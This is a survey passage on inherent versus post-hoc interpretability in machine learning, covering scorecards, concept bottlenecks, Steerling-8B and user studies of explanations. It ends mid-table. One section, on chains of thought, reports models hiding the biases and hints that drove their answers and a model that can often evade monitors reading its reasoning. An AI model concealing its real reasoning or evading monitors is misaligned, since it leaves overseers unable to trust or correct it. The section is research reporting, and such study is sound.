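A scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number weights, which a person can add up without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

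| Patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

A patient whose total is above 1 should have a diagnostic test. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she should be tested. Without hypertension she would score 0. The doctor can work this out directly, without a counterfactual search or a SHAP score.

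Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model to whole numbers can discard most of what the model learned. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model whose weights are 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25, followed by many more small values. Rounding leaves 5, 6 and a row of zeros. If twenty of the lost weights were about 0.25 and all applied to one patient, they would have added 5 points, about as much as the first variable. Optimising methods instead search among whole-number weights. One of them, RiskSLIM, produced a score that intensive care units use in treating patients.

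Every step in the calculation of a small tree or scorecard is visible, so the explanation covers the whole prediction. However, the calculation doesn't show the reasons behind the numbers. A doctor can see that women get 6 fewer points on a scorecard, but cannot tell from the table how much of the difference comes from biology and how much from how patients came to be included in the data.

### Additive models

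A scorecard can only add a fixed number of points when a condition holds. A generalised additive model replaces those points with a curve for each feature:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a function of one feature, so people can plot and read it. The link function g converts the outcome to a scale on which adding makes sense. For a probability p, it is usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

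Suppose the payment company fits such a model with a third feature, the time of purchase. For a transaction at 3 a.m. with both warning signs, the curves might give these values:

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | −4.0 |
| New device | +3.0 |
| Wrong address | +2.0 |
| 3 a.m. | +0.5 |
| Total | 1.5 |

The probability of fraud is then 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or 0.82. Correcting the address subtracts 2 from the total and lowers the probability to 0.38. In a daytime transaction where the time curve is at zero and only the address is wrong, the same correction lowers the probability from 0.12 to 0.02. The address contributes exactly 2 in both cases, but only on the log-odds scale, so a customer who thinks in probabilities still needs the final conversion.

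Without a link function, an additive model cannot match the original fraud scores, for the same reason that no straight-line formula can. A term for the pair solves this at the four corners:

x1 + x2 − x1·x2

People can still read a pair term by drawing it as a heat map over its two features. But 10 features form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so algorithms have to select a few.

*Explainable boosting machines* are additive models of this kind, with added terms for selected pairs of features. Boosting builds a model from many small trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. If each tree uses a single feature, the trees for that feature can be added into one curve. The curves can contain sudden steps, which smoother methods would blur. Rudin and colleagues report that mortality jumped at about retirement age in one medical dataset.

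Boosting does not naturally keep a model small. When a model has hundreds of features, a reader can examine any one feature's curve but cannot follow a whole prediction, so the model is decomposable but not simulatable.

People may also infer too much about the world from the curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that different sets of curves can give the same predictions. The simplest example is adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another, which software can prevent by centring every curve on zero. Correlated features are harder to deal with. If the two fraud signs always occur together, contributions of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as 5 and 0, or 0 and 5.

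Zhang and colleagues showed this with simulated data in which the outcome depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6. Feature 5 was the square of feature 3 plus a little noise. An additive model built from small neural networks had an average error of 0.528 with the correct three features and 0.539 when feature 3 replaced feature 5. Someone with only the data would have little reason to prefer the correct model. Methods that penalise overlap between curves choose arbitrarily between two identical features. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several good models to compare.

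Each set of curves is still faithful to its own model, but it may not show what distinguishes fraud from honest purchases.

### Prototype networks

Curves for single features are little use for photographs, where one pixel means almost nothing on its own. A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of stored training pictures. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, dates from 2019, and Rudin was among its inventors. It works in four steps:

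1. Convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each patch.
2. The network compares every patch with each stored prototype, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
3. The most similar patch gives that prototype its score.
4. A weighted sum of these scores gives the score for each species.

If a bird's head matches one sparrow prototype with a similarity of 0.9, and that prototype has a weight of 2, the match adds 1.8 to the sparrow's score. If its wing bars match another with a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 1, they add 0.7, for a total of 2.5. During training, the method moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same class, so people can see that patch. On a benchmark of 200 bird species, the network was about as accurate as comparable black-box models.

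The explanation is part of the model's computation, and its final sum is exact. The weak point is the first step, because people cannot follow how the convolutional layers turn pixels into vectors. A reader can see that the network matched two heads but not whether the match depended on colour, shape or texture. Researchers later developed a post-hoc tool to find out which of these properties a prototype responds to, although the model was designed not to need post-hoc explanation.

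Seeing the prototypes helps people notice bad ones. A network for mammograms might store a patch of text as a prototype, such as a patient number left on the image. Deleting that prototype is easy, but it can bias the model by leaving one class with fewer prototypes than the others. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues still listed systematically replacing bad prototypes as an open problem.

### Concept bottleneck models

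A concept bottleneck model makes its intermediate step a list of named properties. One part of the network predicts the concepts from the input, and another predicts the outcome from the concepts alone:

input → concepts → prediction

Suppose a model for breast scans computes

score = −2 + 3 · (irregular border) + 2 · (calcium deposits)

and the first part of the network rates the two concepts at 0.9 and 0.2. The score is −2 + 2.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. A radiologist who can plainly see calcium deposits may change the 0.2 to 1, which raises the score to 2.7. A probe offers no such control, because the prediction does not pass through it.

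This design needs a label for every concept as well as the outcome, so someone has to mark the borders and deposits in the training scans. It may also lose accuracy. If the shape of the surrounding tissue matters but isn't on the list, the second part of the network never receives that information. Gao and colleagues describe this loss of accuracy as a frequent trade-off, although some variants reduce it by representing each concept with a vector instead of a single number.

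The bottleneck shows how the concepts led to the score, but the step from pixels to concepts is as opaque as in any other image network, so nobody can see directly why the model rated the border 0.9.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, have no named concepts. They change the arithmetic of each unit so that the network's own weights give a score for every input feature. An ordinary unit without a constant multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. For weights w scaled to length 1, this equals ‖x‖ · cos θ, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and θ is the angle between input and weights. A B-cos unit computes

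‖x‖ · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ)

With B = 1 this is the ordinary unit. With B = 2, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the largest possible output instead of half. Units respond strongly only when input and weights point in nearly the same direction, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

The same output equals |cos θ|^(B−1) · (w · x), a weighted sum with rescaled weights. So for any particular input, every layer acts as a linear formula. Multiplying the layers together gives one formula for the whole network, and its terms add up to the prediction.

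For a single unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the input has length 5 and cos θ is 0.6, so the output is 5 · 0.36 = 1.8. The linear formula for this input has weights (0.6, 0), so the two features contribute 1.8 and 0.

Those contributions correctly describe the sum, but they do not show the effect of removing a feature. Without the second feature, the input is (3, 0), which points exactly along the weights, and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The second feature had a contribution of 0, yet it lowered the output by changing the angle between the input and the weights. B-cos explanations are therefore native and cover the whole output, but they can fail agreement when a feature is removed.

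People usually see the result as a heat map. Unlike most saliency maps, it comes from the model's own calculation, but it still shows only where the evidence is, not how the network used it. Researchers have since adapted trained language models to use B-cos units.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, is the largest attempt so far to apply the concept bottleneck to language. Madsen and colleagues built it at their company, Guide Labs. The company has an interest in the results below, and nearly all of them come from its own tests.

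To build a list of concepts, the researchers first had a language model tag 44 million short passages. They then grouped about 14 million different tags by meaning and merged the groups into 33,732 named concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice. A smaller model then marked which concepts occurred in each passage of the training text.

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in hidden words and writes in blocks of 64 tokens, whereas most language models produce one token after another. At each position its main network produces a vector h, which an ordinary model would convert directly into a score for every possible token. The concept layer first splits the vector into three parts:

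h = Σ kᵢ · Kᵢ + Σ uⱼ · Uⱼ + ε

Each kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a named concept is present, and Kᵢ is the direction the model has learned for that concept. The uⱼ and Uⱼ are the corresponding strengths and directions for about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned without labels, and the residual ε is whatever remains.

The score for a token is the dot product of h with that token's weights, so it splits into the same parts. Suppose the score for "mortgage" is 5:

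| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Home loans": strength 0.9, effect on this token 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Other named concepts | 0.5 |
| Unlabelled concepts | 1.3 |
| Residual | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.0 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, removing "home loans" while keeping the other parts fixed lowers the score to exactly 2.3. After the main training, the researchers limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts, so a reader has to look at no more than 160 contributions.

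The total is exact because ε is defined as the remainder, so the equation would hold even if the concepts were meaningless. Training therefore has to make the split informative, partly by rewarding concept strengths that match the labels and randomly dropping parts of the residual so that the model learns not to depend on it.

#### How much the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by adding up the sizes of the three contributions, ignoring their signs, and taking the share that belongs to concepts. In the "mortgage" example this is 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Steerling averaged 87.6%, rising to 89.3% after further training to follow instructions.

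These figures count named and unlabelled concepts together. The unlabelled concepts, about three quarters of the full list, were given no meaning before training, so people have to work out afterwards what they represent, much as they do for the features of a sparse autoencoder. The two groups also overlapped more after instruction tuning, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes to the figures.

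Even a small residual can decide between two words. Suppose "mortgage" scores 5.0 and "loan" scores 4.8, with a residual of 0.5 for "mortgage" and 0 for "loan". Without the residual, "mortgage" would score 4.5 and "loan" would win. The researchers tried removing the residual, which would have raised coverage to 100%, but the model lost so much ability that they kept the residual.

The evidence that the names are accurate is moderate. An AI judge rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promotes most, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. In a separate study, people who saw only lists of words typical of a concept found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. When they rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, the AI-written names averaged 4.0 and names written by other people averaged 3.5. However, that study tested the list of concepts,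 not what Steerling's internal directions encode.

Placing the concepts on the model's computational path was not enough to make them respond to interventions. After the main training, the researchers added a concept's direction to earlier layers to steer the text towards that concept. About a third of the concepts stayed inactive no matter how strong the intervention was, because the model had not been trained with such changes. Short training phases with injected concepts improved the response, which is consistent with the validity condition.

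#### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer takes up 4% of Steerling's parameters. This share is smaller in larger models, because the list of concepts stays the same while the rest of the network grows. It would be 89% in a model with 10 million parameters and less than 1% in the largest current models.

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the layer makes learning less efficient by training small models with and without it, using amounts of computing power that spanned a factor of about 1,000. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary models that write from left to right. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. The models with the layer improved slightly faster as computing power increased, but the researchers attribute this to a handicap in the smallest models, whose networks are too small for the list of concepts. Extrapolating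 from the small models gave a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72.

Concept detection, coverage, the separation of named from unlabelled concepts, and the match between names and tokens also improved with scale. The curves fitted to these measures are rough, with computing power alone explaining between 49% and 75% of the variation.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged 57.8%, so Steerling was about 10% behind in relative terms. It beat Llama 2 7B, which scored 48.2%, but trailed OLMo 2 7B, which scored 67.3%. The gap was wider after training on instructions, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests and five comparable models averaged about 45%.

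The competing models differ from Steerling in training data and computing power as well as design, so these scores do not show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance. The comparison between small models with and without the layer is better evidence of that. The competing models also date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so it is still unknown whether the approach works in models that capable.

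#### What the concept layer leaves out

The "mortgage" example shows that "home loans" added 2.7, but not how the network identified the passage as being about home loans. That happens in the layers before the concept layer, which hold nearly all the parameters and are as hard to interpret as those of any other language model.

Steerling uses Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, to connect an output to the words of the prompt. Its baseline is the marker that hides a word during training. This is a better choice than an embedding of zeros because the model has learned to treat the marker as a hidden word. However, the method averages gradients over blends of the marker and the visible words, and training included no such blends. Steerling can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output.

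### Weight-sparse transformers

A concept layer adds a readable stage to an otherwise ordinary network. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify the rest of the network. The transformer, the standard design for language models, normally connects nearly every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. Connecting 1,000 units to 1,000 others takes a million weights, and each unit takes part in many unrelated calculations. A weight-sparse transformer keeps most weights at zero throughout training. With ten incoming connections per unit, the same layer would have only 10,000 nonzero weights, and a person could trace where each signal came from.

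According to Gao and colleagues, limiting a network's connections during training produces compact circuits that people can interpret. Pruning, by contrast, removes connections that a network has already learned to use. The interpretable parts are components the model itself computes with, so the explanation doesn't depend on a surrogate or reconstruction.

Sparse models waste much of the capacity of current chips, which are built to multiply full grids of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered among them. Sparsity also reduces what a model can do, and the method is hard to scale up. Leo Gao and colleagues have therefore tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps between the two, so that what people learn from the sparse model can help them understand the dense one.

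Giving a unit fewer connections does not give it a meaning. A unit with only ten inputs may still respond to several unrelated things, and people who study a weight-sparse transformer have to work out what each circuit does after training. Steerling's designers, by contrast, named 33,732 concepts before training began.

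## Methods that fall between the two approaches

Weight-sparse transformers are one of many methods that combine design with later analysis. Three questions help classify these methods. Did the designers intend part of the model to serve as the explanation? Is that part on the path of the computation, as Gao and colleagues require? Does a separate procedure compute the explanation? The answers are yes, yes and no for a short scorecard, and no, no and yes for a gradient saliency map. Harder cases have other combinations of answers.

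### Transparent models that are too large to read

Suppose the payment company switches to a linear model with 5,000 yes-or-no features. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present, and the company blocks a payment if the total is above 0. Every weight is part of the calculation, but nobody will read all 5,000, so the company adds a program that lists the ten largest contributions.

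For one payment, ten features add 0.3 each to the fraud score and 400 others subtract 0.01 each. The total is 3 − 4 = −1, so the payment goes through. The list shows only the ten features that point towards fraud, so a reader would expect the company to block the payment, even though each number is exact. Adding a line to show that the remaining features contributed −4 would make the list much less misleading.

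The model is decomposable in Lipton's sense but not simulatable, and the list is a post-hoc explanation of it. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) argues that such cases are common. ("Ante-hoc" is another word for inherent.) A transparent model gives people something to reason from, but a person or program still has to do the reasoning, and whether that succeeds depends on the reader's expertise as well as on the model. Even a linear model with three weights is unreadable if its inputs are numbers from an embedding.

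People can also misread a small model. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people tended to pick the feature at the top of a decision tree as the most important. In the two-question fraud tree, the device question comes first, but putting the address question first would not change any transaction's score.

A program can sometimes find a counterfactual exactly. The tree gives a score of 1 to a transaction whose only warning sign is a wrong address, and the neighbouring leaf, for a weaker address sign, has a score of 0. A program can therefore read the counterfactual "correct the address" directly from the tree. Sokol and Vogt call an explanation *endogenous* if it comes directly from the model and uses the model's own features, and *exogenous* if it comes from a separate model or a different representation of the data. They think this difference matters more than whether the explanation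 was computed after training.

This is a good reason not to distrust every later calculation. Anyone can check the list of ten contributions against the 5,000 weights, but a neural network has no comparable list to check a LIME explanation against.

### A surrogate that replaces the original

The two-question tree stops being a surrogate once the company uses it to make decisions. Its explanations change from exogenous to endogenous, although the tree stays the same. For a transaction with signs of 0.48 and 0.48, the network's score is 0.96, so the company blocks the payment, but the tree's score is 0.

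If the company replaces the network with the tree, the same payment goes through. The explanation "neither sign reached 0.5" is now correct, because that is the rule the company applied, but the rule may have missed a fraud.

Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its *fidelity*, which is how often it makes the same decision as the original model. Once the tree makes the decisions itself, it has no other model to match, so the company has to test its accuracy instead. The tree may have copied the network's mistakes because it learned from the network's scores, but people can now see its rules and correct them. "Post-hoc" therefore describes how an explanation relates to a particular model, since the same tree can be a post-hoc explanation of the network and an inherent explanation of its own decisions.

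### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are harder to place because no separate tool computes them. In older language models, a recurrent network read the text and produced a vector hᵢ for each word. Attention gave each vector a weight aᵢ, and the prediction depended on the weighted sum:

summary = Σ aᵢ · hᵢ

A model uses its attention weights to compute its output, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* lists attention among the intrinsic methods. But the inventors of attention introduced it to improve translation rather than to explain models, and the weights apply to vectors, not words. In their 2024 paper on new paradigms, Madsen and colleagues point out that the recurrent network can mix or move information between words before attention is applied.

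Suppose a model reads the review "not good", and each word's vector is a single number that is positive for praise. The network carries information from "not" forward to "good", so the vector at "good" is −1, and the vector at "not" is −0.5. With weights of 0.9 on "good" and 0.1 on "not", the summary is −0.95, so the model correctly classifies the review as negative. A heat map of the weights highlights "good" and barely marks "not", even though the vector at "good" might have been +1 without "not".

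Jacovi and Goldberg describe how the dispute developed in 2019. Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction for a given text almost unchanged. If such weights existed, it was hard to see why the original ones should count as the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised this test and compared whole models instead. They trained models that imitated the original's predictions with different attention weights, but also found that some attention weights carry useful information.

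Jain and Wallace's test assumes that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, whereas comparing whole models assumes that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The fraud example contradicts the second assumption. A network with one hidden unit and a network with two can give every transaction the same score by different steps, so an explanation of those steps should differ between the networks. Finding different attention weights in models that make the same predictions is therefore evidence against attention as an explanation of the models' behaviour, but not as an explanation of their computation.

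### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck is a clearer case of interpretable design, since its prediction passes through concepts that people named in advance. But concept leakage can still occur, as with the "sports" unit that also carried information about gender.

The earlier model for breast scans computes score = −2 + 3 · (irregular border) + 2 · (calcium deposits). Suppose one hospital mostly scans patients whom doctors already suspect of having cancer, and the network can recognise that hospital's scanner. If the network adds 0.1 to the border rating for every scan from there, the score rises by 0.3 and the predictions become more accurate. A radiologist who sees a rating of 0.8 instead of 0.7 is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

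Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs attribute this failure to the label, not to the causal claim. The failure also undermines the design's main practical advantage. If the radiologist corrects the border rating to 0.7, this also removes the information about the hospital, so the prediction may get worse even though the rating is now right.

Leakage is a particular risk when both parts of the model are trained together, because training then reinforces any signal that improves the final prediction. One remedy is to give the extra information its own channel. Gao and colleagues describe hybrid bottlenecks that predict from both the named concepts and an unlabelled vector, much as Steerling uses unlabelled concepts. CB-LLM, a version for language models, also trains the unlabelled channel to contain no information about the concepts. With an unlabelled channel, though, the named concepts explain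 only part of the prediction. If they add 1.1 to a score and the unlabelled channel adds 1.5, they account for 42% of the total.

Gao and colleagues classify these hybrids as intrinsic designs that give up some faithfulness for better performance. Post-hoc tools can help check them. For example, if a probe can predict from the concept ratings which hospital made a scan, the ratings may be leaking information, although real differences between the hospitals' patients could produce the same result.

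### Why built-in explanations need testing

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Neural module networks illustrate why, because their structure is readable but may not describe what they actually compute. To answer a question about a paragraph, such a network might run the program find-max-num(filter(find())), which finds relevant passages, filters them and picks the largest number. Each step is itself a black-box network, so "find" might already discard the irrelevant passages and leave "filter" with nothing to do.

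Showing that an explanation helps people does not test whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would quickly learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and they would do better at their task, but the map would still not show which words the model used.

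Nor do they expect any explanation to pass every test. An explanation that simplifies a model leaves something out, so researchers can always look for an input that exposes the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this hunt for counterexamples unproductive. They want measures of *how* faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or range of inputs. The two-question tree, for instance, matches the fraud network perfectly if each sign is fully present or absent, but not for signs in between. (A short scorecard escapes the argument, because it leaves nothing out.)

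### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is text that a language model writes before its final answer. It resembles a built-in explanation because each word becomes part of the input for the next and can affect the answer. But training usually rewards the answer rather than an accurate account of how the model reached it, so the text may omit other factors that drove the answer.

*Do models say what they learn?* describes an experiment on loan decisions that rewarded a 7-billion-parameter chat model for following simple biases, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The model learned to decide entirely by attributes such as nationality or gender, but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning.

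Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Exame also reports a reply by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for omitting the hint counted as faithful by other measures. An explanation that omits the hint is incomplete, but its steps may still describe part of the model's reasoning.

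If developers penalised a model whenever a monitor found a shortcut in its written reasoning, the model might also learn to stop mentioning shortcuts without taking fewer of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes a safety report in which Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors so that it can still monitor the reasoning.

A model can still need its written steps to reach the answer. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitors that read its reasoning, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. This suggests that on hard problems the model needs to write down at least some of its real working.

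A chain of thought is not necessarily more faithful than an explanation written after the answer, even though the model writes the chain on the way to its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compared the two in eight open models that answer questions about photographs. The researchers removed one object from each photograph, measured how much the answer probabilities changed, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. Explanations written after the answer matched the size of these changes better than chains written before it. The chains sometimes omitted objects whose removal changed the probabilities a lot and mentioned objects whose removal hardly changed them. However, the researchers asked for short visible chains and switched off the models' own reasoning modes where they could, so the result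 may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

### Three ways to train for explanation

In a 2024 paper, Madsen and colleagues identify three approaches that combine one belief from each camp: that the model should be prepared for explanation during training, and that its architecture need not be restricted.

*Faithfulness measurable models* make explanations easy to test. They are trained on texts with hidden words, so the inputs in a deletion test are no longer unfamiliar to them. A program can then search for the explanation that scores best on this test. Researchers have applied this to RoBERTa and GPT-2, two widely used language models, without changing their architecture. The search is the difficult part because even 20 words can be ranked in about 2.4 billion billion ways.

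The *learn-to-faithfully-explain* approach trains a model so that a chosen explanation method describes it well. In one version, an explainer network selects a few words and a second network makes the prediction from them. If the two are trained together, they can develop a code. The explainer might select "the" for every good film review and "a" for every bad one, and the second network would learn to predict from those words. The predictions would be accurate, but the selected words would explain nothing. Training the networks separately can prevent this, although the explainer may still be wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

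*Self-explaining models* produce both a prediction and an explanation of it, as chatbots do when asked to explain an answer. The same parameters produce both, so the explanation could in principle draw on all the information used to make the prediction. But the people who write or rate the training examples cannot see how the model works, so training favors explanations that sound right. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to make such explanations faithful.

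Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes a partial solution from Scale AI. Researchers trained models to report when a cue in the prompt had influenced them, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. They then rewarded both these models and standard ones for following such cues to wrong answers. All the models learned to exploit the cues, but those trained to report them almost always did so, while the standard models usually did not. The method relies on researchers knowing what influenced the answer, and here they knew because they had planted the cue. It is harder to train a model to report influences that nobody has identified.

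### A difference of kind or of degree

The three questions from the start do not divide these cases into two groups.

| Explanation | Did designers build it in to explain? | Is it on the path of the computation? | Does a separate procedure compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a short scorecard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ten largest terms of a 5,000-feature model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tree that imitates a network | No | No | Yes |
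| The same tree after it replaces the network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attention weights | No | Yes | No |
| Ratings in a concept bottleneck | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chain of thought | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Word scores for a model trained with hidden words | Partly | No | Yes |
| Gradient saliency map | No | No | Yes |

A single explanation comes either from a post-hoc method or from the model's own calculation. A surrogate remains a separate model however well it imitates the original, while the points on a scorecard are the calculation itself. A whole model can combine both kinds of explanation. Steerling, for example, has a built-in concept layer but uses Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, to connect its output to the prompt.

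People can trust some explanations more than others, and an explanation's origin is not enough to determine how much. In the table, a concept rating with leakage has the same three answers as the points on a scorecard. The radiologist can be sure that changing the border rating will change the score, but needs separate evidence that the rating measures only the border.

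## What people can do with explanations of either kind

Suppose the payment company shows its fraud reviewers an explanation with every blocked payment. They might use it to predict how the model will score other payments, notice when the model has blocked an honest customer, discover that the model relies on something irrelevant, or decide more accurately which payments to release. Researchers have tested people on all four tasks, and an explanation that helps with one often doesn't help with another.

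### Predicting the model's output

People can predict the output of a small transparent model well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants could see its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in how people behaved on those apartments had to come from the presentation.

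In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model came closest. The test statistics imply that they beat the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights.

Heat maps can also help people learn to predict a model's answers, at least when the model follows a simple rule. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 people study a classifier's answers to sample pictures, with or without heat maps, and then predict its answers to new pictures without maps. One classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on backgrounds such as snow. Another sorted leaves, and a third sorted ImageNet photographs, half of which it had mislabelled. The table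 gives the percentage of answers people predicted correctly in the last of three sessions.

| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Uninformative map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |

The uninformative map marks whatever stands out to the eye, regardless of the classifier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) concludes from the same experiment that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but this holds for only two of the three classifiers. None of the six heat-map methods improved predictions on ImageNet when results were averaged over all three sessions.

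Written explanations from language models seem to help too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Do all birds fly?", and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version, such as "Do some birds fly?" People predicted more accurately after reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. However, they always made predictions without the explanation first, so practice may account for part of the gain. Colin and colleagues had objected to the same order in an earlier experiment.

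Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants because the models are cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that these models could score above 0.7 on several datasets given only a task description and the class names. A high score may therefore have nothing to do with the explanations.

Questions about changes are harder for people than questions about the case in front of them. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tested people on linear weights and decision trees and found that they were less accurate at counterfactual questions than at predicting the model's output. The fraud customer's question about correcting the address is counterfactual.

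### Noticing the model's errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the model's weights corrected the estimate less than those who could not, by about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations.

There was no such difference in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people correct the model less when there was no warning, but with the warning, the difference was not significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

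That study compared visible weights with no explanation, so it cannot show how interpretable models compare with post-hoc tools. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on the same tasks, with 950 participants in 19 studies. They used Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, and three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet scores small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores, so its heat map shows the scores that it adds up. ProtoPNet is the prototype network described earlier, and ProtoTree arranges its comparisons with prototypes in a decision tree.

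In one task, participants saw a single prediction about a bird's species with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

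People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Two of the interpretable models helped them somewhat to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but this advantage did not carry over to ImageNet photographs. There, people believed right predictions more often than wrong ones by 15.6 percentage points with Grad-CAM and by 1.6 with BagNet.

In a harder task, people saw four candidate answers, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. When the classifier's first choice was right, people picked it 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%. When the classifier was wrong, people using Grad-CAM found the correct answer only 26.4% of the time. The comparison is rough, because each method explained a different network and the researchers simplified the prototype explanations.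 For ProtoTree, they asked participants to judge only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues consider such simplification unfair to the other methods, since complexity makes an explanation harder to use.

Examples sometimes help people more than heat maps do. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to accept or reject a classifier's labels. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heat map or the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class. For ImageNet's mostly everyday categories, people were right 72.4% of the time with confidence alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with the examples. If the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the lorikeets in the training pictures looked different from the bird being labelled, whereas a heat map only highlighted the bird.

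For dog breeds, the examples lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, because people who don't know dogs couldn't tell similar breeds apart. A third of these images contained tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. On unaltered dog pictures, weighted to match the usual mix of easy and hard cases, the examples gave the best results of any method. In a follow-up, 11 machine-learning researchers were also more accurate with examples than with Grad-CAM (76.7% compared with 68.0%).

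### Finding a false cue

The participants who learned that the husky classifier relied on snow had sample pictures with snow in them, but an auditor may not know which cue to look for, or may have no pictures that contain it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this situation with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers were sound, and others relied on an artificial cue that the researchers had added to the training pictures. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

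| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
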